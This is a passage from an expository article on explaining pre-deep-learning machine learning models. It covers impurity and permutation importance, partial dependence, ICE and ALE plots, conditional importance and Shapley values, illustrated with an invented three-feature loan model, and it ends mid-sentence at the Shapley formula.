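# Explaining machine learning models before deep learning: feature attribution, rule extraction and surrogate models, and their limits

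## The models, and what people wanted explained

Explaining a machine learning model means telling people why it produces its outputs. The problem is older than deep learning. For decades, most models in practical use worked on tables. Each row described a case, such as a loan applicant or a patient, and each column, called a *feature*, held one named property of that case, such as income or age. Researchers explained these models with rankings of the features, accounts of a single prediction, sets of rules, readable copies of the whole model, and reasons addressed to the person affected by a decision. Some of the best-known methods date from after 2015, when deep networks already dominated research, and financial firms still rely on these methods.

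### From columns to a score

A model of this kind is a formula, sometimes a very long one, that turns the values in one row of data into a number. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) defines an algorithm as a procedure that people run on data, and a model as the result. For example, a lender might start with records of past loans and who repaid them. The training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the formula until its scores closely fit those outcomes. The lender then uses the formula to score new applicants and approves loans for those who score above a chosen cut-off.

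A linear model, the simplest kind, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression, which is common in credit scoring, uses a curve to convert that sum into a probability. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on single features (is income above 30,000? is the applicant over 25?) that ends in a score. People can read small linear models and small trees directly, because the weights or branches are the whole computation.

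A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, often hundreds, each grown on a different random sample of the rows. Boosting also combines many trees, but builds them one after another, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A person can read any single tree in either model, but not hundreds at once. A support vector machine draws the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest margin on either side. Where that boundary is curved, the score of a new case depends on its similarity to selected training cases, and no feature has a weight of its own. A small neural network passes the features through one or two layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. An engineer can print every weight, but can learn very little from a weight between two unnamed units.

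The line between readable and unreadable models is less firm than this list suggests. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposed a strict test, which a model passes if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of features fails, as does a very deep tree, while a compact neural network might do better than either. Even a short list of weights can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Even so, Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models with logistic regression and cited interpretability as a reason.

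### The loan example

A very small invented model is enough to show how most explanation methods work and where they go wrong. It has three features, each of them 0 or 1. Income, *I*, is 1 for an applicant with a high income. Savings, *S*, is 1 for an applicant with substantial savings. Postcode, *P*, is 1 for an address in the richer of two districts. The formula is

score = 10 + 40·*I* + 30·*I*·*S*

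and a score of 60 or more means approval. Half the applicants have a high income and half have substantial savings, and the two are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. Postcode always equals income: everyone with a high income lives in the richer district, and nobody else does. That leaves four kinds of applicant, in equal numbers.

| Income *I* | Savings *S* | Postcode *P* | Score | Decision | Applicant |
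|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | refused | Ben |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | refused | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50 | refused | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 80 | approved | Ana |

The average score is (10 + 10 + 50 + 80) / 4 = 37.5. Ana has a 1 in every column, so she scores 80 and gets a loan. Ben has a 0 in every column, so he scores 10 and does not get one.

This small model has two awkward properties that large models share. The first is an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Because of the product *I*·*S*, savings add 30 points to the score of an applicant with a high income and nothing to anyone else's. There are therefore several answers to how much savings matter: 30 points for Ana, 0 for Ben, and 15 on average across all applicants.

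Postcode does not appear in the formula, but someone who saw only the applicants and their scores could not find that out, because the formula 10 + 40·*P* + 30·*P*·*S* gives each applicant the same score as the actual formula does. To tell the two formulas apart, an investigator would have to ask for the score of someone with a high income in the poorer district, and the data contain no such person. Querying a model at combinations of inputs that hardly occur in its training data is called *extrapolation*. The model will return a number, but no past case shows whether that number is sensible.

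### What kinds of explanation there are

The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so anyone can check it by hand. A model made of a thousand trees is a *black box*, meaning that people can query it for outputs but its workings are too complex to read. A *post hoc explanation* is an account of such a model that a separate procedure produces after training. Lipton contrasts it with transparency, which means understanding how the model itself works, and points out that people's explanations of their own decisions are also post hoc, since people give them without examining how their brains work. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) divides methods into *model-specific* ones, which use the internals of one type of model, and *model-agnostic* ones, which need only inputs and outputs.

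A *global* explanation describes the model over all cases, and a *local* one describes a single prediction. "Income matters more than savings" is a global statement about the loan model, while an account of Ben's 10 points is local. *Feature attribution* can be either. It gives each feature a number for its share in a prediction or in the model's accuracy. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the term only for single predictions, where most methods divide the gap between the score and some reference point among the features. If the reference is the average score, Ana's gap is 80 − 37.5 = 42.5 points, which the method has to divide between her income, her savings and possibly her postcode. Sarpong and Commey mainly argue that every method relies on assumptions to make this division, and that people who report attributions should report the assumptions too.

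A *surrogate model* is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one, either on all cases or only on cases similar to a particular one. Its *fidelity* is how closely it reproduces the complex model's outputs. For example, the rule "approve anyone with a high income" matches the loan model's decision for three of the four kinds of applicant, but not for those with a high income and no savings, so its fidelity is 75%. Fidelity differs from accuracy. If the loan model were bad at predicting who will repay, a perfect copy would be just as bad but still have a fidelity of 100%.

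### Four jobs behind one request

People want explanations of models for different reasons. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the literature on who uses explanations and listed seven objectives. Most methods developed for tabular models serve four of them: debugging or improving the model, learning about the subject it describes, justifying a decision, and contesting one.

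Engineers usually want explanations for debugging. Lipton retells a case, which Caruana and colleagues first described in 2015, of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. An accuracy score computed on records from the same hospitals would not reveal this problem, so someone has to check how the asthma column affects the output.

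Questions that sound the same can need different answers depending on whether someone wants to debug a model or learn about its subject. Suppose a loan model does not use postcode, but postcode carries exactly the same information as income in the data. An engineer who asks whether postcode affects the model needs only the answer "no". That answer would badly mislead a social scientist who wants to know whether postcode predicts creditworthiness. *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019) makes a related distinction: a few examples or a local analysis of features may satisfy a regulator who has formal points to check, but a scientist wants understanding.

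The loan officer justifying a decision and Ben contesting it need different things from an explanation, though they might well use the same one. The officer needs a reason that is true of the model and that a customer can follow. Ben needs grounds for saying that the decision was wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as having enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. They separate it from *recourse*, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. They use "justification" more broadly, to mean the case for using a model on anybody at all. The developers and the institution have the burden of proving that case, while a person contesting a decision has to find the error alone. A *counterfactual explanation*, which gives a smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the decision,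 suits recourse well. Ben, for example, learns that he needs both a high income and savings. Huang and Grote argue that it is an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the computation, which are among the things a person contesting a refusal would most like to find.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) roughly divides the uses of explanations by role, with debugging for data scientists, reliability checks for regulators and transparency for consumers. Suresh and colleagues argue against tying needs to roles. A patient may spot a mistake that no developer would notice, and a lawyer or an activist may contest a decision on someone else's behalf.

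For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. They found that explanations mostly went to the engineers who had built the model, for checks before release, and seldom to the people affected by its decisions. None of the interviewees reported deploying a global method. Most of the organisations already using explanations belonged to one non-profit partnership on AI, so the sample was hardly representative. Frequent use for debugging also does not show that the debugging worked. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook-style treatment, no explanation tool specialised in debugging had yet succeeded commercially, and attribution does not always lead to a fix.

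### From MYCIN to boosted trees

The first programs that explained their own conclusions used rules that people had written, an advantage that later models lost. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the early 1970s, advised doctors on severe bacterial infections. It was an *expert system*, a program that reasons with if-then rules supplied by human specialists. One rule said that if an organism was rod-shaped, gram-negative and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, then there was strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae.

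*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, revised from a 1977 paper) describes how a doctor could question MYCIN. When the program asked whether the infection came from the hospital, the doctor could type WHY, and it would print the rule in English, separating the conditions it had already established from the one still open. A second WHY showed the larger goal that the rule served. HOW, followed by the number of a condition, showed the rule behind that condition or a reminder that the doctor had supplied the fact earlier. MYCIN explained a conclusion by printing the rules that had produced it, so the explanation's fidelity to the program's reasoning was not in question.

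This facility began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own history, Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in the programming language Lisp, and the team then realised that an English version would also help physicians. In a later survey, 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a computer consultant.

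The same explanations recorded the computation fully and faithfully, which helped with debugging, but they were much less useful to students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey described an attempt to teach medicine from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbade tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program did not contain that reason, so printing its rules could not reveal it. Students also could not learn why MYCIN tested one hypothesis before another, since the program often tried its rules in the order in which people had typed them in.

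Models trained on data had no written rules to print, so researchers had to find other ways to explain them. Some tried to extract rules from trained neural networks. Duch, in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, lists a 1988 paper by Saito and Nakano on a medical diagnosis system among the early work, and by 1995 the field was large enough for a review, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman published random forests together with a way to score the importance of each feature. LIME (2016) explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it, and SHAP (2017) uses game theory to divide a prediction among the features. Other researchers preferred to train models that people could read from the start.

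Most of these methods are now used on boosted trees. *TabTune* (2025), a paper on a software library for tabular data, calls boosted trees the de facto standard for predictions from tables and notes that deep networks have often struggled to beat them consistently. *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) cites newer competitors, including TabPFN-2.5 and Google Research's TabFM, which are networks pretrained to make predictions on tables they have never seen. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported uses of AI, against 10% for transformers, the networks behind language models. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explanation method. Feature importance was the most common at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%, and more than half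 the firms used three or more methods.

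## Ranking the inputs and plotting their effects

Analysts usually start by ranking a model's features by importance, with one number for each feature. That number does not show whether raising the feature raises or lowers the prediction, so they often also plot the prediction against the feature's value. Most methods for ranking and plotting change the values in a column and record how the model's output changes. When features are correlated, this can create rows that resemble no real case, and the results can then be badly wrong.

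### Impurity importance

Trees provide a ranking as a by-product of training. To grow a tree, the algorithm repeatedly divides a group of cases in two, each time choosing the test that makes the outcomes within the new groups most alike. For a yes/no outcome, a common measure of how mixed a group is is the *Gini impurity*, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of "yes" cases. It is 0 if every case has the same outcome and 0.5 if the cases divide equally. *Impurity importance*, or Gini importance, adds up how much each feature reduces it:

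1. At each split, take the impurity of the group and subtract the average impurity of the two new groups, weighted by their sizes.
2. Multiply the result by the share of all cases that reached the split.
3. Credit that number to the feature that the split tests.
4. Add up each feature's credits within a tree and, for a forest, average them over the trees.

Suppose a bank trains a tree to predict approval in the loan example. One applicant in four gets a loan, so the impurity at the start is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. The first split, on income, produces a group of refusals, with impurity 0, and a group in which half the applicants get loans, with impurity 0.5. The weighted average is 0.25, so income is credited with a reduction of 0.125. The second split, on savings, separates the mixed group perfectly. This lowers the weighted average to 0, so savings is credited with a reduction of 0.25.

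Savings look twice as important as income, although approval requires both. A tree that tested savings first would fit just as well and reverse the two importance scores. Either tree could also test postcode instead of income, because the two columns are identical. A forest averages over many trees, which evens out the effect of the order in which each tree tests the inputs, but also splits income's importance between income and postcode.

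### Permutation importance

The method that Breiman proposed in 2001 for random forests works on any model, because it needs only predictions. To find the importance of one feature, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Measure the model's error on rows with known outcomes.
2. Shuffle the values of that feature among the rows and leave every other column alone.
3. Run the same model, without retraining it, on the altered rows and measure the error again.
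4. Subtract the first error from the second.

For *N* rows, a model *f* and a measure of error *L*, the importance of feature *j* is

(1/*N*) Σ [*L*(*y*, *f*(*x* with *j* shuffled)) − *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*))]

where the sum runs over the rows, *x* is a row's features and *y* its outcome. Breiman's original version scores each tree only on the rows that its random sample left out, known as *out-of-bag* rows. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, a critique of the method, concede its attractions: it is cheap, has no settings to tune and is easy to explain to people outside statistics.

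If the score itself is the true outcome in the loan example, the error before shuffling is zero. Shuffling income gives half the applicants a different value. Their scores move by 40 points if they have no savings, a squared error of 1,600, and by 70 points if they do, a squared error of 4,900. These errors average 3,250, and since only half the applicants change, the mean squared error rises by 1,625. Shuffling savings also gives half the applicants a different value, but it changes the score only for those with a high income, by 30 points. A quarter of all applicants therefore have a squared error of 900, and the mean squared error rises by 225. Shuffling postcode doesn't change the score, so its importance is 0.

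This ranking agrees with the formula. Income's importance is about seven times that of savings, although its average effect on the score is less than four times as large (55 points compared with 15), because squaring gives extra weight to big changes. The 30 points that depend on both features count towards both features' importance. This helps find features that matter only in combination, which a test of each column on its own could miss, but it means that the importance values are not shares of a fixed total.

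### Columns with many categories

Both rankings can go wrong even when no features are correlated. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) tested them on data in which no feature was related to the outcome. In each of 1,000 runs, the researchers generated 120 cases with five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories, and randomly assigned each case one of two equally likely outcomes. A sound measure should have treated the five features alike.

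Gini importance gave much higher scores on average to the continuous feature and to those with many categories. Permutation importance averaged close to zero for every feature, as it should for useless features, but its scores varied most from run to run for the 20-category feature. An analyst has only one data set, so that feature could easily rank first by chance.

Strobl and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. The first is how standard trees choose their splits. A feature with two categories can divide the cases in one way, one with four categories in seven ways, and one with twenty in 524,287 ways. The algorithm takes the best split it can find, so a feature with more possible splits is more likely to be chosen by chance. Features that appear in more trees, and nearer the top, can change more predictions when an analyst shuffles them, which explains why their permutation importance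 varies widely.

The second cause is the *bootstrap*, the usual way of giving each tree its own sample. The algorithm draws as many rows as the data set contains but puts each one back after drawing it, so some rows appear more than once and others not at all. The repeated rows exaggerate chance patterns. The researchers showed this by applying an ordinary statistical test of association to features and outcomes that had no connection. The test behaved correctly on the original samples but found associations too often on bootstrap samples.

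To remedy both, they used *conditional inference trees*, which choose a feature by a significance test that allows for its number of categories, and grew each tree on a sample drawn without replacement (63.2% of the rows in their experiments). In a second simulation, they made the two-category feature informative and counted how often permutation importance ranked it first.

| Chance of a "yes" in the two categories | Standard forest | Forest with both corrections |
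|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

Picking one of the five features at random would succeed 20% of the time, so the standard forest did no better than guessing when the effect was weakest. Gini importance failed to pick out the informative feature even when that feature's effect was strongest. The bias also worsened predictions. With the strongest effect, the standard forest misclassified 40% of new cases and the corrected one 34%, while a perfect model would have misclassified 30%. The gain was smaller on real data from 876 sites in plant RNA, where the error fell from 29.0% to 27.9%. Most features in that data had the same number of categories, and the two forests ranked them in broadly similar ways.

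### Plotting the effect of a feature

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced *partial dependence* plots, also in 2001, to show how a model's predictions change along the range of a feature. The analyst picks a value *v*, writes it into the feature's column for every row, runs the model on all the altered rows and averages the predictions. Repeating this for a series of values gives a curve:

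PD(*v*) = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x* with feature *j* set to *v*)

In the loan example, setting everyone's savings to 0 gives scores of 10 for the low-income half and 50 for the high-income half, an average of 30. Setting everyone's savings to 1 gives scores of 10 and 80, an average of 45. The plot for savings therefore rises from 30 to 45, which hides that savings raise the score only for high-income applicants, by 30 points.

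Averaging can also hide an effect. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated 1,000 cases in which a feature lowered the outcome for half and raised it just as steeply for the other half, depending on the sign of another feature. The partial dependence plot for boosted trees trained on this data was nearly flat, although the feature had a strong effect in every case.

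They solved this by leaving out the averaging. An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plot draws one curve for each row, showing how that row's prediction changes as the chosen feature varies and the others stay fixed. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves. For savings in the loan example, the ICE plot has one flat line at 10 and one line from 50 to 80, which makes the interaction obvious. If the feature had no interactions, all the lines would be parallel.

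With hundreds of rows, the curves start at different heights and are hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also proposed a *centred* version, which shifts every curve to start at zero, and a version that plots the slopes. They applied the centred plot to a trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The average curve was flat, as though the choice of treatment made no difference. But the individual curves ranged from 3 points better to 3 points worse on a standard symptom scale, and the model generally predicted that married patients would do better on therapy and unmarried patients on the drug.

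This kind of plot describes the model, which may have learned an interaction that does not exist in patients. To check, the researchers simulated data in which treatment did not interact with anything, trained the same kind of model on them and plotted the results. They then placed the real plot among 19 of the simulated ones. A viewer guessing at random would pick out the real plot one time in twenty. They judged it clearly identifiable, though they do not report showing it to people who had not seen it before. In a second test, on a model of wine quality, they found only modest evidence of a real interaction.

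### Extrapolation

Shuffling a column is meant to break its connection with the outcome, but it also breaks its connection with the other columns. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model whose features include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them depend only on how it happens to extrapolate. Partial dependence and ICE plots create the same impossible rows because they also change a feature without adjusting the rest.

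Hooker and Mentch measured the damage with a simulation where they knew the correct ranking. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, the sixth had a weight of 0, and the last four had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All ten had the same range, so the correct ranking followed the weights. In each of 50 runs, they generated 2,000 cases, trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression, and ranked the features by permutation importance.

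When all ten features were independent, the three kinds of model gave the same, correct ranking. When the first two were correlated at 0.9, forests and networks ranked that pair above the three other features with a weight of 1, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression still ranked the features correctly. In further runs with 100 to 5,000 cases, larger samples removed the effect when the correlation was weak and reduced it when the correlation was strong.

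A smaller simulation shows the cause. The outcome was equal to one feature, *x*₁, plus noise, while a second feature, *x*₂, was correlated with *x*₁ at 0.9 but had no effect of its own. On a chart of the two features, the cases lay along the diagonal, leaving two corners empty. Shuffling *x*₂ moved many cases into those corners. A tree has no data there, so it predicts the average of the training cases in whichever of its regions covers the corner. In some trees those cases lie at the high end of the diagonal, and in others at the low end. The forest averages these predictions, and the result changes with *x*₂, which makes *x*₂ look important.

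Neural networks failed in a different way. When Hooker and Mentch trained networks on fresh samples of the same kind, the predictions were similar where there were data but varied widely in the empty corners. These erratic predictions increase the error after a feature is shuffled, which makes the feature look more important. Linear regression did well because the simulated outcome was linear, so a straight line was still correct in the corners, but real outcomes can't be relied on to be linear.

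Adding the term 100·*I*·(1 − *P*) to the loan formula shows how bad this can get. The term gives 100 extra points to anyone with a high income in the poorer district. No such applicant exists, so every real score stays the same, yet the importance of postcode rises from 0 to 2,500 and that of income from 1,625 to 6,875. The partial dependence plot for postcode, previously flat at 37.5, now falls from 87.5 in the poorer district to 37.5 in the richer one, as though living in the poorer district raised an applicant's score. Savings, which are independent of the other features, keep their importance of 225.

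Analysts can spot some extrapolation on an ICE plot by marking each curve at the row's actual value. Goldstein and colleagues did this for the wine model. For many low-alcohol wines, the predicted quality fell and then rose as the pH increased, but the rising part of the curves had no marks. The data contained no low-alcohol wines with a pH that high, and they concluded that the model had probably extrapolated the rise from stronger wines.

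### Accumulated local effects

For plots, the main alternative is *accumulated local effects*, or ALE. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced the method, and he and Jingyu Zhu published the journal version in 2020. It moves each row only a short distance from its true position:

1. Divide the range of the feature into intervals, usually with equal numbers of cases in each.
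2. For each case in an interval, run the model twice, with the feature set to the upper and then to the lower end of that interval, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest, and shift the finished curve so that its average is zero.

If *z*₀, *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the ends of the intervals, the height of the curve at a value in interval *m* is

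ALE = Σ (average of *f*(*x* with *j* set to *z*ₖ) − *f*(*x* with *j* set to *z*ₖ₋₁)) − constant

where *k* runs from 1 to *m*, and each average covers only the cases in interval *k*.

Averaging local differences also avoids a flaw in the simpler method of plotting the average prediction for the cases that have each value. In the loan example, that method would give 10 for the poorer district and 65 for the richer one, wrongly attributing the whole effect of income to postcode. ALE instead compares two predictions for the same case, changing only the input being plotted. Apley illustrates this with the formula *x*₁ + *x*₂². The *x*₂² term is the same in both predictions and cancels, so each difference is the width of the interval, and adding up the widths gives the correct straight line for *x*₁.

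To test the method, Apley trained a tree with 100 end points on 200 simulated cases with that formula and two strongly correlated features. The ALE curves came close to the true effects, but partial dependence was far off at low values because it used predictions from corners that contained no data. He then added noise to the outcome and trained a neural network on each of 50 fresh samples. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

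ALE also takes less computation. It needs two predictions for each case however many intervals the analyst chooses, while partial dependence needs one prediction for each case at every point on the curve. With 50 points, partial dependence needs 25 times as many predictions as ALE for one feature and 625 times as many for a pair. In a typical recent use of ALE, *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a paper on rule-based prediction, divides each continuous feature into 20 intervals and plots the feature's effect on the predicted risk in a survival model.

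When features interact strongly, even an ALE curve for one of them may have no clear meaning. For the formula *x*₁·*x*₂ with correlated features, partial dependence gives a flat line for *x*₁ and ALE gives a U-shaped curve. Apley thinks neither is plainly better and advises looking at the pair's joint effect. ALE also depends on short steps, which a column of zeros and ones does not allow. In the loan example, the only possible step in income produces a low-income applicant in the richer district, so ALE has to extrapolate just as partial dependence does.

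### Retraining and conditional shuffling

There are two main ways to rank features without creating impossible rows. One is to train a new model without the feature and record how much the error grows. The other is *conditional* shuffling, which gives each row a new value that is plausible given its other features. Hooker and Mentch also tried combinations, such as shuffling a column and then retraining.

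Each remedy has drawbacks. Removing features one at a time requires training a new model for each one. It also measures how well a different model could do without the feature, rather than how much the model in use relies on it. Conditional shuffling keeps the original model but requires a second model of how each feature depends on the others. Researchers know this dependence in a simulation, but in practice they have to estimate it.

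In *Conditional Variable Importance for Random Forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) derived this second model from the forest itself. To score a feature, their procedure first selects the other features that are noticeably correlated with it (at 0.2 or more in their simulation). It then divides the cases into cells at the thresholds where a tree splits those other features, and shuffles the scored feature's values only within each cell, where the cases are fairly similar. The resulting loss of accuracy, averaged over all trees, is the feature's conditional importance.

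They also explained why ordinary permutation importance misleads. A feature's score is zero, on average, if the feature is independent of both the outcome and the other features, so a positive score can result from correlation with other features alone. Conditional importance is zero if the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond what is in the other features, which is closer to what most people want to know.

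Their simulation had twelve features, and the first four were correlated with each other at 0.9. Two of these four had a weight of 5, one had a weight of 2 and one had no effect. Four independent features had weights of the same sizes, and the rest had no effect. Over 500 runs, ordinary shuffling greatly overstated the importance of the correlated group. With conditional shuffling, the correlated and independent features with a weight of 5 scored about the same. The correlated features with small or zero weights still scored too high, though by much less than with ordinary shuffling.

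Strobl and colleagues counted it as a success that features with equal weights received about equal scores. But Hooker and Mentch prove that, for linear models, retraining and conditional shuffling both reduce the importance of a correlated feature, because the others can partly replace it. By their formula, exact conditional shuffling of a correct linear model would give each correlated feature in the 2008 simulation only about 13% of the importance of an independent one with the same weight. The cells in the forest procedure are too coarse to hold the other features fixed, so the procedure probably corrects only partly for correlation. Whether this partial correction is a fault depends on whether the analyst wants to know a feature's weight or what it adds to the other features.

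The loan example is the most extreme case of this difference. The table gives the rise in mean squared error under each method, first for single features and then for income and postcode together.

| Change | Ordinary shuffling | Conditional shuffling | Retraining without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,625 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings | 225 | 225 | 112.5 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income and postcode together | 1,625 | 1,625 | 812.5 |

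Conditional shuffling gives income a score of 0, since among applicants with the same postcode everyone has the same income. Retraining also gives 0, because a new model can use postcode instead. Someone who read only the first three rows of these two columns would conclude that savings were all that mattered. Only the test on the pair shows how much the model loses without either, which is why Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling correlated features together and then retraining. (The retraining figures are half the size because a new model predicts an average where information is missing, while shuffling supplies wrong values.)

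### The 2026 proposals

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three further ways to limit extrapolation. The first refines conditional shuffling. It converts each column to a common bell-shaped scale using the rank order of its values, then predicts the feature being shuffled from the others on that scale. It shuffles only the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions and converts the results to the original units. The new values never fall outside the range of the real ones. Borgonovo and colleagues give a proof that the new rows follow the same distribution as the originals if the features have a *Gaussian copula*, meaning that after the conversion they depend on each other as jointly normal variables do.

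The second proposal applies the same conversion to *knockoffs*, which are artificial columns built to resemble the real ones and their correlations. The third computes two importance scores from ALE, one from the squared differences across the intervals and one from the squared slopes.

They tested all three on Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation. With an exact conditional measure and a perfect model, each correlated feature should have an importance of 0.033, and each independent feature with the same weight should have 0.176. Both shuffling methods came close to these values for linear regression and neural networks, but their results varied more for random forests. Neither ALE score worked, since the first was far from the correct values and ranking, and the second gave the correlated pair the same importance as the independent features, as if there were no correlation.

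This was a favourable test for the shuffling methods, because Hooker and Mentch had generated the data with a Gaussian copula, exactly as the proof assumes. As in the original study, ordinary shuffling inflated the importance of the correlated pair for forests, but this time it did not do so for neural networks. The new networks had an average squared error of about 0.01, the same as the noise in the data, so they had learned the linear formula almost perfectly and probably extended it correctly into the empty corners.

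On real data the effect was larger and the two corrections disagreed. Borgonovo and colleagues used the Boston Housing data, which records house prices and 13 features for 506 districts. In one of their models, a linear regression that included the products of pairs of features, ordinary shuffling ranked the share of land zoned for large plots first, with an importance of about 220. House prices in these data have a variance of only about 84, so shuffling that one column made the predictions far worse than guessing the average price. The first of the new methods reduced the score to 0.72, and the knockoff method only to 54. There is no correct answer for these data, so we can tell that the original figure was inflated but not which correction is better.

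Extrapolation affected random forests most in the simulation, but on the housing data it affected them much less than it affected the regression. Tree predictions are averages of outcomes in the training data, so even when wrong they cannot go far outside the range of real prices. A regression with products of features has no such limit. The good results for plain linear models in the simulation therefore do not extend to every regression.

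### What to check before trusting a ranking

A ranking may change when the analyst runs it again, because both the shuffling and the training of a forest are random. Strobl and colleagues therefore advised in 2007 repeating the analysis with several random seeds, and in 2008 growing enough trees for the results to settle. If two features swap places between runs, their order isn't evidence that one matters more than the other.

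Some forest software tests whether a feature's importance is above zero by dividing its average importance by its standard error to get a *z-score*, but this test can be unreliable. Strobl and Zeileis (2008), in *Danger*, simulated it for forests of 100 to 500 trees and samples of 100 to 500 cases. Adding trees made a feature more likely to pass, because the standard error shrinks as the number of trees grows, and the user can choose any number. Adding cases made a feature less likely to pass, and when the sample was large compared with the number of trees, the test never detected even a relevant feature. Strobl and Zeileis recommend using the unscaled importance instead.

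If some features have many more categories than others, impurity importance is unreliable, and a standard random forest's permutation importance may be too. If some features are strongly correlated, the analyst can score them as a group or compare ordinary shuffling with a method that retrains the model. Hooker and Mentch made this comparison for a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Most features ranked similarly under both methods, but temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling and quite unimportant after retraining. An analyst who kept only the features ranked highest by shuffling might have chosen temperature over the year, and might have ended up with a worse model.

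Such a disagreement does not show which ranking is right. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that ordinary and conditional measures often give drastically different results when features are highly correlated, and that both have serious shortcomings. Which measure to use depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the income column arrives corrupted needs ordinary shuffling, because corrupted data would also produce impossible rows. A lender deciding whether it can stop collecting a feature needs to retrain the model without it.

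Borgonovo and colleagues check whether extrapolation is affecting a ranking by comparing the distribution of the model's predictions before and after shuffling. In the housing regression, ordinary shuffling produced many predictions far outside the usual range, and their first method removed most of them. The comparison takes little extra work, because the analyst has already computed both sets of predictions. It can miss extrapolation, though, because a forest's prediction for an impossible row may look ordinary. Even a stable ranking unaffected by extrapolation describes only one model, and another that predicts equally well may rely on different features.

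## Dividing one prediction among its inputs: Shapley values

Importance rankings describe a model over many rows, but people often ask about a single prediction. Ana's score of 80, for example, is 42.5 points above the average of 37.5. The most common way to divide this gap among her income, savings and postcode is to use the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory that most practitioners know through the software package SHAP.

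Hiding one feature at a time gives Ana's income and savings too much credit in total. Without her income, the estimate is the average of her scores with a high and a low income, (80 + 10) / 2 = 45, so hiding income lowers the estimate by 35 points. Hiding savings gives (80 + 50) / 2 = 65, a loss of 15. The two losses add up to 50 points, which is more than the gap. Starting with no information and revealing one feature gives too little credit. Income alone raises the estimate from 37.5 to 65, a gain of 27.5, and savings alone raise it to 45, a gain of 7.5, for a total of only 35 points. The totals are wrong because income and savings interact, so the credit for each depends on whether the analyst already knows the other.

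### Averaging over orders of arrival

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied how people might divide what they earn together as a group. He imagined the members arriving one at a time, and credited each with the rise in the group's earnings when they joined. Because that rise depends on who is already there, he averaged it over all possible orders of arrival. For models, features take the place of people, and a feature arrives when the analyst learns its value.

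The calculation needs a *value function*, *v*(*T*), which defines the model's "prediction" when the analyst knows only the features in a set *T*. Game theorists call this set a *coalition*, with the features as its players. One option, the *interventional* rule, copies the missing values from randomly chosen applicants, regardless of the known features, and averages the resulting scores. For Ana it gives 37.5 with no features, 65 with income, 45 with savings and 80 with both. Adding postcode changes none of these numbers, because the formula does not use it.

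Only the order of income and savings therefore matters. In half of the six possible orders, income comes before savings and gets 65 − 37.5 = 27.5 points, which leaves 80 − 65 = 15 for savings. In the other half, savings come before income and get 7.5 points, which leaves 35 for income. On average, income gets 31.25 points and savings get 11.25. Postcode gets 0, and the three shares add up to 42.5.

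In general, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

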